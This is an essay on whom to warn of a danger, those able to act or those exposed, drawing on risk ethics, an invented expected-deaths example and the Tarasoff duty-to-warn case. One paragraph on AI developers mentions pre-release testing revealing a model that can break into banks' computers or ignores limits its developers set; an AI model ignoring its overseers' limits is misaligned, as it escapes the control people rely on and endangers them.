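# Whom to warn of a danger: those who can act or those who are exposed

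## Why the people who can act and the people at risk are often different

Anyone who learns of a danger before others do has to decide whom to tell. Doctors, engineers, police officers and emergency managers all face this decision in their work. It is easy when the person in danger can also do something about it, but often the person who can act is someone else.

Suppose a valve at a chemical plant starts to leak poisonous gas. An operator in a control room upwind can shut it in under a minute. Ten thousand people live downwind, and the gas will reach the first houses in five minutes. A worker who spots the leak clearly should call the operator, but it is less clear whether anyone should also sound a siren. If the operator succeeds, the residents come to no harm by not knowing, and a siren might send some of them into the street, where they would be worse off if the gas did come. If the valve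 sticks and nobody has warned them, they lose the few minutes in which they could have shut their windows. And if the valve closes but is thirty years old, some of them would want to know that before renewing their leases.

The *addressee* of a warning is the person or body to whom someone directs it. The operator is the addressee of the worker's call, even if a cleaner overhears it and also learns of the leak. A *warning* means telling someone of a danger in time for it to matter to what they do or decide, so how late is too late depends on the decision. News of the leak the next morning comes too late for someone deciding whether to shut a window, but in time for someone deciding whether to move house.

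Two rules for choosing whom to warn compete in cases like this one. Under the *capacity criterion*, a warning should go to those who can prevent or reduce the harm, here the operator. Under the *exposure criterion*, it should go to those who would suffer the harm, here the neighbours. The moral arguments for the first rest roughly on preventing harm, and those for the second on what people are owed because they would bear it. A warner with enough time and the means to reach everyone can follow both rules. They conflict when telling more people has drawbacks, or when the warner tells the people with capacity and regards the job as done. A warner who tells some of the people who could use the news and withholds it from others gives a *selective warning*.

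### Four combinations of exposure and capacity

A person may be exposed to a danger or not, and able to reduce it or not, which makes four combinations.

| | Can reduce the harm | Cannot reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Would suffer it** | A cyclist heading for an icy bridge | An airline passenger, already in the air, after a mechanic has left an engine panel loose |
| **Would not suffer it** | A landlord who lives elsewhere and whose tenants' boiler leaks carbon monoxide | A newspaper reader in another country who comes across a story about the boiler |

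Three of the four cases present little difficulty. Both criteria support telling the cyclist about the ice, and neither gives a reason to seek out the foreign newspaper reader. Only the capacity criterion supports calling the landlord, who will never breathe the fumes. But hardly anyone would object to the call, least of all the tenants, who want the boiler mended. Telling the people who can act usually helps the people who are exposed, and disputes about it tend to concern side issues, such as whether the warner breaks a confidence by speaking.

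The airline passenger is the hard case. The capacity criterion gives no reason to tell the passenger about the panel, and doing so would cause fear and perhaps a commotion that distracts the crew. People may still disagree about whether to tell the passenger, and more evidence about the engine will not settle the matter. Those who favor telling must hold that knowledge is worth having even when it cannot change the outcome, perhaps because the passenger would want to write a message to someone at home. Opponents must be comfortable with the crew knowing something about the passengers' lives that the passengers do not.

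Evidence does matter to another part of the dispute, whether the exposed people really are unable to act. The warner usually makes that judgement, and from a distance. Ten thousand neighbours will include some with a car already running, some with asthma and an inhaler upstairs, and perhaps an off-duty engineer who knows the valve. A warner who wrongly counts them as helpless is unlikely to find out, because people who have heard nothing cannot correct the mistake. Warning people who have no use for the news, however, draws complaints straight away. A warner who learns only from complaints will therefore tend to warn too few people.

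### Capacity, responsibility and detail

"Able to act" has two meanings, and in almost every large-scale case some people are able to act in one sense but not the other. *Individual capacity* is what one person can do alone to avoid or reduce a harm, such as shutting a window or driving away. *Collective capacity* is what many people can do together, through votes, markets, courts or protest, to make others reduce it. No neighbour can replace the old valve, but a few thousand of them might sue the owner or get the council to refuse the plant its next permit, and the owner might then replace the valve.

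The capacity criterion picks different people to warn depending on whether it counts collective capacity. If only individual capacity counts, the warning about the valve goes to the operator and the plant's engineers. If collective capacity counts too, the warning goes to the whole town, and the criterion comes much closer to the rule of warning those who are exposed. But collective action is slow, so a lawsuit is no help against gas that arrives in five minutes. It also depends on numbers in a way that shutting a window does not. Warning every household might achieve a lot politically even though warning one achieves next to nothing, so a warner cannot measure the warning's value by asking what each listener could do alone. Even a town that could win a lawsuit may never organise to file one.

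Who gives the warning also matters. A *risk imposer* is a person or firm whose own conduct creates the danger, such as the company that owns the plant, while a bystander, such as a jogger who smells gas at the fence, only learns of it. Most people would expect more of the company than of the jogger, since the company endangers the neighbours and profits from the conduct that does so. The company also knows more about the plant, including details such as the age of the valve. But the neighbours' power as a group is largely the power to make the company spend money, so the company has a motive to conclude that only its own engineers can do anything useful and that only they need to know. That conclusion may be correct, but it deserves a closer look when a risk imposer reaches it than when a bystander does.

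People can be told that a danger exists without being given its technical details. A plant's neighbours can learn that a leak could reach their homes without learning which valve is weak, where it is and what pressure would burst it. Those details would help an engineer fix the valve, but they would also help a saboteur. A warning's *misuse risk*, the added danger that it will help someone cause the harm, usually lies mostly in the details. A reason to withhold the details is therefore not necessarily a reason to hide the danger, though people often treat it as one. Sometimes, however, the bare fact is enough of a clue, as when burglars hear that a particular make of lock has a fault and go looking for it. A warning without details is also harder to check, so the people warned have to take the warner's word for it.

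### What a warning is for

Whether to warn people who can do nothing depends partly on what warnings are for. In *Warnings*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Solomon (1995) writes that they should tell people of a possible future danger and advise them how best to reduce their exposure to it. Warning against every potential danger would be unreasonable, so Solomon proposes warning only when it is likely to do more good than harm. Few people know that aluminium dust can explode in some circumstances, so it deserves a warning. Adults already know that knives are sharp, and a label saying so may do net harm, because people grow used to warnings and stop noticing them.

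On this account, a message to the airline passenger is at best half a warning, because it comes with no advice. It would probably also fail the test of doing more good than harm, at least if "good" means injuries avoided. But the test does not define "good". If it is good for people to be able to make informed decisions about their own lives, a warning can pass without preventing any injuries. Solomon's examples do not require a choice between these meanings, because a person handling aluminium dust or a kitchen knife is both exposed to the danger and able to take care.

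Definitions of the verb "to warn" differ in a similar way. Adelia Carstens's *Speech act theory in support of idealized warning models* (2002) examines the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's definition, in which a person who warns you speaks so that you can stop something bad from happening to you. Carstens thinks the definition is incomplete and adds that the speaker also wants you to know something, though still so that you can prevent the harm. She then compares the safety instructions for ten brands of hair-dryer with a standard four-part model of a good warning: a signal word such as "danger", a statement of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction on how to avoid it. For someone who cannot avoid the hazard, the fourth part would be blank and the third would make little sense.

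In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle held that warning is more like advising than requesting, and that a speaker who warns need not be trying to get the hearer to take evasive action. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), he sorted the things people do with words by their basic point. Two of his categories are representatives, which commit the speaker to the truth of a claim, and directives, with which the speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. "Warn" can be used for either. "I warn you to stay away from my wife" is a directive, and "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" is a representative. Searle added that a warning may be both at once but need not be. The handbook chapter *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions* similarly describes unconditional warnings as generally having the point of an assertion, and it treats conditional ones as a combination of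 speech acts.

Everyone will agree that telling a walker in the middle of the field about the bull is a warning. If the walker's foot is stuck fast in the fence, it is still a warning on Searle's account, because the speaker is telling the walker something true that bears on the walker's interests. On Wierzbicka's account, it is hard to see how it could be one, unless the speaker still hopes the foot will come free.

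In *The Felicity and Discursive Structure of Warnings on Tobacco Advertisement in Nigeria*, Ayodele (2017) lists Searle-style conditions for a successful warning. The speaker believes that a future event will happen, that it is against the hearer's interest, and that the hearer may not realise it, and the speaker vouches for the claim. None of these conditions concerns what the hearer can do. Yet Ayodele describes the Nigerian messages as a means of prevention. The government tells people that smokers are liable to die young so that they will give up smoking. The wording states a fact and gives no instruction, but it is intended to change behaviour, so the grammar of a warning is a poor guide to its purpose.

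If Searle is right, it is possible to warn the trapped walker, but doing so may still be cruel or pointless. His account doesn't settle whether anyone ought to give a warning, though it does reject the claim that people who cannot act are by definition not candidates for one. Defining a warning by its bearing on what people "do or decide" also allows for warning such people, because someone who cannot escape a harm may still have decisions to make about it, including whether to accept a risk that no amount of care would remove.

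*Warning Triggers in Environmental Hazards* (Cova, Dennison and colleagues, 2017) divides the emergency manager's decision into three questions: who should take protective action, what the best action is, and when it should start. With a warning trigger, managers settle all three in advance. They might decide, for instance, to tell a certain community to leave if a wildfire crosses a certain ridge. According to Medical Xpress' *As hazard warnings increase, experts urge better decisions* (2016), the geographer Thomas Cova complains that researchers tend to study one or two of the questions at a time, although officials have to answer all three together. An official who gets two of the answers right can still get the third wrong, for example by sending the right advice in time to the wrong group.

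Here "who" means who should take protective action, so the framework assumes that people have the capacity to act. It is less useful for people who have no protective action to take. But it does show how much capacity depends on timing. With five minutes' notice, the plant's neighbours can shut their windows. With an hour, most of them can leave, and with a year they can take the owner to court. The same people therefore move from one column of the table to the other depending on when someone warns them. A warner who waits until nobody can act, then gives their helplessness as the reason for saying nothing, has helped to cause it.

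Companies that develop advanced AI face this choice because they often learn of a hazard before anyone outside does. When they test a model before release, their staff may be the first to see that it can break into a bank's computers, or that it ignores limits they have set. Such harms could reach almost everyone, since almost everyone depends on banks, hospitals and power grids, but only a few bodies can reduce them: the developer, some rival developers, governments, and the firms that run or defend the affected systems. The developer is a risk imposer when the danger comes from its own model. It is closer to a bystander when its model finds an old flaw in another company's software, although it has also built a tool that could exploit the flaw. A developer that asks itself Cova's three questions can often identify a software company or government agency that should act, and what that body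 should do. It may have no protective action to suggest to the general public, and it then has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to tell them nothing.

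## The moral arguments for each criterion

Most of the arguments for the two criteria come from philosophical work on other subjects, such as famine relief, pollution and voting. They have to be adapted to warnings, which is easier for some of the people at risk than for others. A good argument for warning a neighbour who can shut a window may give no reason to tell the airline passenger about the loose engine panel, so it helps to test each argument against the passenger's case too.

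### Preventing harm

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, which leads quickly to the capacity criterion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, utilitarians hold that one should always choose the alternative with the best consequences. But a warner has to choose before knowing the consequences. The entry describes an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced despite a 50 percent chance that a heavy load will bring it down. If the bridge holds, anyone who judges purely by the outcome has to say that the engineer did the right thing, which doesn't help the next engineer decide. The usual answer is to multiply the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) lists this figure, the expected value, among the technical meanings of "risk".

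For a consequentialist, the best person to warn is whoever would reduce the expected harm most if told, and that is usually someone who can act on the danger, such as a worker who can close the plant's valve. The possible harm to the plant's ten thousand neighbours matters a great deal, but warning them is useful only if it changes something. The passenger's fear and the chance to write a message home also count as effects of a warning. A consequentialist might therefore decide either way about telling the passenger, but would decide by weighing these effects rather than by asking what the airline owes.

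In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argues for a duty to help from the premise that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Singer also defends a stronger version, in which only a sacrifice of *comparable* moral importance excuses a person from helping. In both versions, the victim's distance and the number of other people who could help make no difference.

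A passer-by who cannot swim can still shout to someone who can, which is an even smaller sacrifice than muddying one's clothes. Singer's principle therefore implies a duty to warn people who can act, as an easy form of rescue. Several people who smell gas may each assume that another has called the operator, but on Singer's view the mere presence of others excuses none of them. What the others have already done does matter. He allows that people who give to a relief fund after many others have given are in different circumstances from those who gave first. Similarly, a caller who learns that the operator is already closing the valve need not continue the warning.

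Singer's pond example has only one passer-by. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), the political philosopher David Miller considers the kind of question that arises when a child is drowning off a crowded beach and someone has to decide who should go in. One possible answer is the capacity principle, which assigns responsibility for putting a bad situation right according to each agent's capacity to do it, so the strongest swimmer should go. Miller objects that the principle runs together how effective a rescuer would be and how great a burden the rescue would impose on them. The strongest swimmer may be fearful and suffer much more from the rescue than a slightly weaker swimmer would. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post on this passage, replies that the burden has no bearing on capacity. If two people are equally able to reach the child, and one is in work clothes and the other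 in a swimsuit, its author thinks they have equally strong duties, even though the rescue would ruin the work clothes.

Whoever is right about the beach, a warner should consider separately how able someone is to help and how much they would lose by helping. The plant manager may be able to stop the leak fastest but stand to lose a week's production, while a safety inspector would be slower but lose nothing. A warner who considers only ability would call the manager, but one who also expects people to put off expensive rescues would call both.

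Miller also objects that the capacity principle ignores who caused the problem. If a man pushes the child into the sea while a champion swimmer sunbathes nearby, the principle assigns the rescue to the swimmer, which seems right while the child is drowning, but it assigns nothing to the man. In Miller's 2007 theory, capacity is one of six factors. Dzah's thesis on the theory lists the others as causal, moral and outcome responsibility, benefit and community. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that even this theory may let states that caused deprivation escape the duty to remedy it. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, treats causing a harm and being able to relieve it as separate sources of duty, and suggests that grounds such as capacity can make up a shortfall left by the others. Ability is therefore a good guide to whom to warn first in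 an emergency, but a much worse guide to who should give the warning or pay for the repair.

These duties do no good if the person who has them does not know of the danger. The champion may be asleep, and the operator's instruments may show nothing. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether people must be aware that what they are doing is wrong, or whether it is enough that they could have been aware of the features that make it wrong. Few would blame an operator who had no way of finding out. A warning therefore makes the rescue possible and removes the excuse of ignorance. Singer makes a similar point about the 1971 famine in Bengal, which was so widely publicized that no person or government could claim not to know about it. People who would rather not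 act have a reason to avoid being told, so a warner may do better to give a dated, written warning.

These arguments give no reason to tell the passenger about the panel unless the passenger can help, but that is not a reason to keep quiet. Anyone who argues for withholding useless warnings, as some have done for asteroids that nobody can deflect, also has to show that the warning itself would do harm.

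### Protecting the vulnerable

Most people believe that they owe more to family, friends and clients than to strangers. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1985) argues that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability, rather than from having taken the duties on, which is the usual explanation. According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, his central claim is that the more one person's interests depend on another's choices, the stronger the other's special duty to protect them. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, a book published the same year, Goodin concludes that people's responsibilities extend much further than they tend to think, because many more people are vulnerable to their choices than they have made promises to.

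Goodin's principle usually supports warning the same people as the capacity criterion, although it sounds like an argument for the exposure criterion. It bases the duty to protect people on their exposure to danger, but that duty may be best served by warning someone else. The plant's neighbours are vulnerable to the operator, whose choice decides whether the gas reaches them. The operator therefore has the duty to protect them and needs the information to do so.

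The neighbours can also be vulnerable to the warner. A neighbour who would shut a window on hearing of the leak depends on the worker to sound the siren, especially if the operator is not answering the phone. The passenger's physical safety does not depend on being told. But Goodin's principle covers interests in general, so it could support telling the passenger if the crew ought to protect their interest in having the chance to send a last message.

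According to *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, people often define vulnerability as a raised risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself, or both. Telling the neighbours about a gas leak can restore some of their capacity to protect themselves, though it does not shrink the gas cloud. If the warner only tells the operator, the neighbours will be just as dependent on the operator at the next leak. Goodin's principle gives a warner some reason to care about this dependence, at least when leaks are likely to recur.

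### The right not to be put at risk

Some philosophers start from what people may do to each other rather than from who can help. Hansson holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, one that stronger considerations can override. In his view, they override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In *Risk and Rights*, Klaus Steigleder (2012) proposes a similar right "not to be exposed by others to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons". He adds a limited right to do things that put others at risk, because otherwise hardly anyone could drive a car or leave the house with a cold.

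Steigleder then sorts risks by whether a general ban would damage people's rights more than a general permission would. People may normally impose a risk if the possible harm is mild or they can fully compensate for it, or if they can control the danger and take care to do so, as careful drivers do. They may not normally impose uncontrolled risks of serious harm, or any risk that could kill a great many people, even one that appears controllable. Steigleder allows three kinds of exception. The first is when the people affected give informed and voluntary consent. The second is an emergency, when a very good chance of saving someone may justify a smaller risk to someone else. The third is when a risk belongs to a practice, such as a market economy or a system of criminal courts, that protects everyone's rights better than the alternatives would, provided society looks after those who lose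 out.

Steigleder illustrates the right with a pistol lying on a table. Smith does not know whether it is loaded, but he points it at Jones and pulls the trigger, and it turns out to be empty. Steigleder says Smith still acted wrongly, and would have done so even if Jones had never noticed.

The example supports the right but makes it an awkward basis for a duty to warn. If Smith wrongs Jones whether or not Jones notices, telling Jones does not remedy the wrong. Smith should put the pistol down, just as the owner of a valve that is too dangerous to run should mend it. The need to tell people comes from the words "sufficient reasons". The owner may believe that its reasons for keeping a thirty-year-old valve are good enough. The neighbours are most likely to find fault with those reasons, but they cannot do so if they have never heard about the valve. This argument holds even if none of them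 could escape the gas.

The argument also supports telling the passenger, though not necessarily during the flight. One of Steigleder's examples is an airline that lets a full plane take off despite technical defects. Following the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, he accepts that the raised chance of a crash already harms each passenger. If it does, each passenger has a complaint even when the plane lands safely, and needs to learn about the defects to make it. But the passenger can complain, or choose another airline, just as well if told after landing.

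John Oberdiek, whose theory Steigleder discusses at length, gives a different account of what is wrong with imposing risks. He thinks a risk narrows a person's safe options, whether or not the person knows it. Someone with hidden traps nearby has fewer safe places to walk. Similarly, if all the red cars of a certain model explode and the blue ones do not, a buyer loses the option of safely driving a red one.

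Steigleder's first objection is that some dangers harm only people with a particular trait. If a toxin makes a quarter of those exposed ill because of something in their bodies, it is hard to see which safe option the other three-quarters have lost. His second is that workmen who dig holes in a pavement also narrow the options of pedestrians, who have to walk round the holes or cross the road. Pedestrians have little grievance about this if the holes are easy to see and there is a safe way past, whereas a trap is objectionable because it is both dangerous and hidden.

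The comparison may weaken Oberdiek's theory, but it helps in thinking about warnings, because a warning makes a trap more like a hole in the pavement. It doesn't restore the lost options, but it lets the person choose among those that remain. A buyer who hears about the red cars can buy a blue one. Someone with traps on every side still has no safe option after being warned, so this argument supports warning people who have at least one safe option left and gives little support to warning the passenger.

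### Consent and having a say

The most direct argument from the ethics of risk for a duty to warn the people exposed is that a company cannot justify a serious risk by saying they have accepted it unless it has first told them about it. But telling them is only part of what consent requires. Steigleder compares a surgeon with an employer. A surgeon may perform a very dangerous operation if the patient agrees to it and will otherwise die. But if a worker agrees to breathe dangerous chemicals because the alternative is unemployment, the employer is still not entitled to expose the worker, since the employer could have made the job safer, while the surgeon did not cause the illness. By the same reasoning, a company cannot make a danger acceptable merely by announcing it to people who have no real way to refuse.

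Consent therefore gives a strong reason to tell the passenger at the gate and almost none once the plane is in the air. It is also hard to apply to dangers that many people share. If 9,999 of the plant's neighbours accept the old valve and one refuses, the company cannot run it only for those who accept it, so large groups need some way of deciding together.

The *all-affected principle* is one proposal for who should take part in such decisions. As Fung and Gray state it in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Theorists disagree about what "affected" means. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* (2020) asks whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or only possibly affected. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) rejects the first reading as incoherent, because whom a decision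 actually affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody could list the voters beforehand. Restating his view in *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He recognises that this means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but adds that the principle then cannot draw the boundaries of a democracy, which is what people wanted it to do.

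A warner faces the same difficulty with the word "affected", since nobody knows which houses the gas will reach until it gets there. It makes sense to count everyone it might reach. Goodin argues that including voters with no stake in a question does no damage, because they will vote at random. But warning people with no stake can add to the misuse risk and, as Solomon pointed out about labels on knives, teach people to ignore warnings.

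The principle concerns influence, not warnings, but people cannot influence a decision they do not know about. Fung and Gray note that several theorists would apply the principle to companies as well as governments, and that some think it should take account of resources such as time, money and information. People can also exert influence without voting, for example by speaking at a council meeting, joining a march or writing an opinion piece. A neighbour who could never mend a valve can do any of these, so the principle strongly supports telling people who have collective capacity but no individual capacity. The history of informing people who live near chemical plants provides some evidence of how far their pressure changes what a plant does. Where no amount of influence could make a difference, as for the passenger during the flight, it is hard to see what a right to a say would include.

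Some exposed people cannot have a say. Goodin's examples include young children and people who are not yet born. He suggests that guardians should represent them, and that a good guardian needs to understand their interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests conflict. An official who hears of a danger in confidence is much like a guardian to everyone who has not been told. A safety inspector might meet both conditions. The owner of the plant may understand the neighbours' interests well but has a conflicting financial interest.

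### When the warner creates the danger

A jogger who smells gas at a plant's fence and the company that owns the plant might know the same facts but have different duties. The jogger has put nobody at risk and so has no risk to justify. The jogger does have the kind of duty to prevent harm that Singer describes, but a quick call to the operator may satisfy it. The company has that duty too, and must also justify the risk to the people who bear it. The arguments from consent, Steigleder's right and the demand for a say all concern the people exposed, and they have more force against the company than against the jogger.

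Steigleder thinks that when the two rights he describes conflict, protecting the people at risk is normally more urgent, because the parties differ in power. The person acting decides whether to create the danger, and the others are simply exposed to it. A company that conceals the danger increases this difference, because it then also controls what the neighbours know.

The capacity criterion has a further weakness when the party creating the risk applies it. The company that runs a plant is often best able to make it safe, so the party most able to act already knows of the danger. The company could fully satisfy the criterion by sending a memo to its own engineers without warning anyone outside, whereas a jogger applying the same criterion would at least have to tell someone else.

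Risk imposers are not always sure that they are imposing a risk. Writing about severe deprivation, Barry (2005) argues that the standard of proof should be much lower than in a court. On this view, agents who merely suspect that they have contributed substantially to the deprivation should try to address it, because mistakes that favour the acutely deprived are less worrying than mistakes that favour the agents. If that holds for physical dangers too, a company that suspects its own valve is the source of a danger should not wait until an investigation is finished to warn people. This will produce some false alarms, and the neighbours will bear part of the burden.

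The point weakens when many people each contribute a little. Steigleder observes that one car's exhaust makes no relevant difference to anyone's health, while the exhaust of many cars does. He concludes that governments have to regulate such risks because no individual driver can prevent them. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts more generally that contributing to a collective harm always creates special responsibilities to its victims. Hardly anyone thinks that drivers should warn the people on each street they pass through. Exposed people have the strongest claim to hear from whoever imposes the risk when one identifiable body creates a serious danger that it does not fully control.

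### An invented example

An example with invented numbers can help compare the two criteria. A hazard has a 2% chance of killing 100,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 2,000. Its operators could halve the risk, but they do not yet know about it. If the warner tells only them, the probability that they act is 0.6. If the warner also tells the public, outside pressure raises that probability to 0.8, but the news helps potential attackers and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

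| Who hears | Probability that operators act | Chance of disaster from the hazard | Added risk of attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Operators only | 0.6 | 1.4% | 0 | 1,400 |
| Operators and public | 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 1,300 |

The 1.4% is 2% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), and the 1.2% comes from the same formula with 0.8 in place of 0.6. Under the table's assumptions, an attack would kill the same 100,000 people, and the operators' repairs would not prevent one. The public warning then saves 100 lives on average. The two policies break even when the added risk of attack reaches 0.2 points (2% × 0.5 × 0.2), which is the original risk times the share of it that the operators can remove times the increase in the probability that they act.

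The more reliable the operators are, the weaker the case for going public, at least on these grounds. If operators would act with probability 0.9 after a private warning, publicity could raise that by 0.1 at most, and even 0.1 points of added risk would cancel the benefit. The example also assumes that the public can only apply pressure. If one person in ten would move away on hearing the news, the public warning would leave 1,170 expected deaths instead of 1,300, and the break-even point would rise to about 0.36 points. A warner who wrongly assumes that everybody is helpless could therefore make the wrong choice, even if only deaths count.

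Counting only expected deaths is open to dispute. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people will die. The expected number of deaths is one in each case, but he thinks the risks are very different and that there can be moral reasons for treating them differently. In the table, a 2% chance of losing 100,000 people likewise counts the same as the certain loss of 2,000.

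The sum also omits any right to be told that does not depend on results. Suppose the public warning added 0.25 points of attack risk instead of 0.1. It would then leave 1,450 expected deaths, 50 more than a private warning, and someone who cares only about the total would tell only the operators. Someone who thinks the 100,000 have a right to know has to decide whether that right is worth 50 expected deaths, or an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of dying for each of them. Accepting that extra risk is easier to defend if the operators created the hazard and are relying on people's consent to it. It is harder to defend if the hazard is natural and the public would gain only the knowledge of something they cannot change, though the example of people with untreatable diseases shows that some may value such knowledge highly.

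The people who have a claim to be warned are also the ones who would bear the added risk of a warning, so the obvious course is to ask them. Asking about a particular hazard would reveal it, but a town's residents could decide in advance what kinds of danger they want to hear about and how much added risk they would accept in return.

A warner may also be unsure whether such claims exist. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, observes that writers on acceptable risk have neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In this example, that uncertainty doesn't matter below 0.2 points of added risk, because the count of deaths and the right to know both support a public warning. Above 0.2 points they conflict, and a better estimate of the attack risk will not resolve the conflict.

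## The Tarasoff killing: the police were told and the victim was not

In the invented example, four in ten private warnings fail because the operators do not act on them. The best-known American case on the duty to warn began with such a failure. In 1969 a psychologist in Berkeley, California, told the campus police that a patient meant to kill a young woman. The police let the patient go, nobody told the woman, and about two months later he killed her.

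### What happened

Prosenjit Poddar came from Bengal to the University of California at Berkeley as a graduate student in 1967. According to the California Supreme Court's ruling on his criminal appeal, *People v. Poddar* (1974), he met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk-dancing classes the following year and took a New Year's Eve kiss to mean they had a serious relationship. She told him she was not interested. He neglected his studies and his health, often wept, and taped their conversations to find out why she did not love him. In the summer of 1969, while she was in South America, he sought psychological help on a friend's advice.

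Most of what is known about the warning comes from the lawsuit that Tarasoff's parents brought against the university, its therapists and its police. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) sets out their allegations, which no trial had yet tested. Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told two campus officers and then wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and stopped further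 attempts to confine Poddar.

Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27 Poddar went to her house, where her mother told him to leave. He came back with a pellet gun and a kitchen knife, found Tarasoff alone, and killed her.

The two rulings disagree about when Moore alerted the police. In the civil ruling, the parents put it around August 20, when Tarasoff was still abroad, while the criminal ruling dates the letter to October, after her return. Even in October there was time to phone her or her family. A warning might not have saved Tarasoff, but she could have avoided being at home alone, her brother might have refused to live with Poddar, and her mother might have called the police when he came to the door.

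Moore had followed the capacity criterion. He could not lock anyone up himself, so he went to people who could, first in person and then in writing. But the officers misjudged Poddar, and Powelson decided to drop the matter.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The trial court threw out the parents' suit, and they appealed. In its first ruling on the case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must give a warning when they determine, or should determine, that one is essential to avert danger from a patient. Under that rule, the therapists should have warned Tarasoff or someone likely to tell her. The court's main reason was the relationship between therapist and patient. Its second was that the "bungled attempt" to confine Poddar may have put him off therapy and made him more dangerous. By that second reasoning,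 the therapists were partly risk imposers and owed Tarasoff a warning because they had added to the danger.

The California Supreme Court reheard the case and replaced this ruling in 1976. It now based the duty only on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, warning others who are likely to tell the victim, notifying the police, or taking some other reasonable step. Warning the victim, which had been the duty itself in 1974, became one way of meeting it. Telling only the police might sometimes be enough, but the parents could argue that it was not enough here, because the therapists knew that Poddar was free and still dangerous.

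The relationship mattered because under common law people generally have no duty to control a dangerous person or to warn the people they threaten. A stranger who overheard Poddar's threat on a bus would have had no legal duty to warn Tarasoff. Courts make an exception for people with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim. They had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease, and the justices reasoned that a therapist's relationship with a violent patient was similar.

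Under the same test, the police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had held Poddar and let him go, but they had no special relationship with him or with her. State law also protected the officers and the therapists from being sued for failing to confine him, so the people best able to stop Poddar were not liable to Tarasoff's family for failing to do so. The only claim that survived was that the therapists had not warned her or someone who would have told her.

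Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue but doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than notify the police. Requiring only that has some appeal as a general rule, since the police, unlike a student, can detain a man. It is much less convincing once the therapist learns that the police have released him.

### The argument from confidentiality

Justice Clark dissented, arguing that patients need to trust a therapist to keep their secrets. Without that trust, he argued, some people who need treatment will stay away, others will hide their violent thoughts, and a therapist who gives a warning will destroy the relationship through which treatment works. Clark added that psychiatrists are bad at telling which threats are real. He cited 989 patients whom psychiatrists had thought too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court decision led to their transfer to such hospitals,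 and in the next year only seven did anything serious enough to be sent back. Clark expected therapists who feared being sued to warn too often or lock up too many harmless people, and he predicted "a net increase in violence".

The majority thought the predicted damage to therapy was speculative. They accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, but considered this reasonable because other warnings might save lives. They added that a warning often intrudes less on a patient than confinement does.

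If only deaths count, the case for a duty to warn depends on whether warnings prevent more killings than the loss of treatment causes. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients a year tell their therapists that they want to kill someone, and 1% of them will do it even with treatment. If therapists keep every secret, ten people die. Now suppose therapists have to warn, and warnings prevent half of the killings they concern, but 200 of the patients stay away or keep quiet and so go untreated. Warnings save four of the eight people whom the other 800 would have killed. If going untreated triples their risk of killing, the 200 kill six people, and the total is ten again. With these numbers, the duty saves lives only if going untreated less than triples the risk.

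Clark's argument does not favor telling the police over telling the victim, because a therapist breaks the patient's confidence either way. Telling the victim may do some extra damage, since the patient often knows the person threatened. But a patient who avoids therapy for fear of exposure probably fears a report to the police at least as much as a warning to the victim.

### California's statute

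In 1985 the California legislature gave therapists a definite way to meet the duty. According to the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), they could meet it by making reasonable efforts to communicate the threat to the victim and to a law enforcement agency. The rule applies when a patient has communicated to the therapist a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

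It was less clear whether this was the only way. *Back to the Past in California* describes a period when court rulings turned the duty to protect back into a duty to warn. The legislature responded with *AB 733* (2006), under which a therapist who warns both the victim and the police is immune from being sued. Another amendment, in force since 2013, renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect". The *California Code, Civil Code* specifies that this did not change the duty itself.

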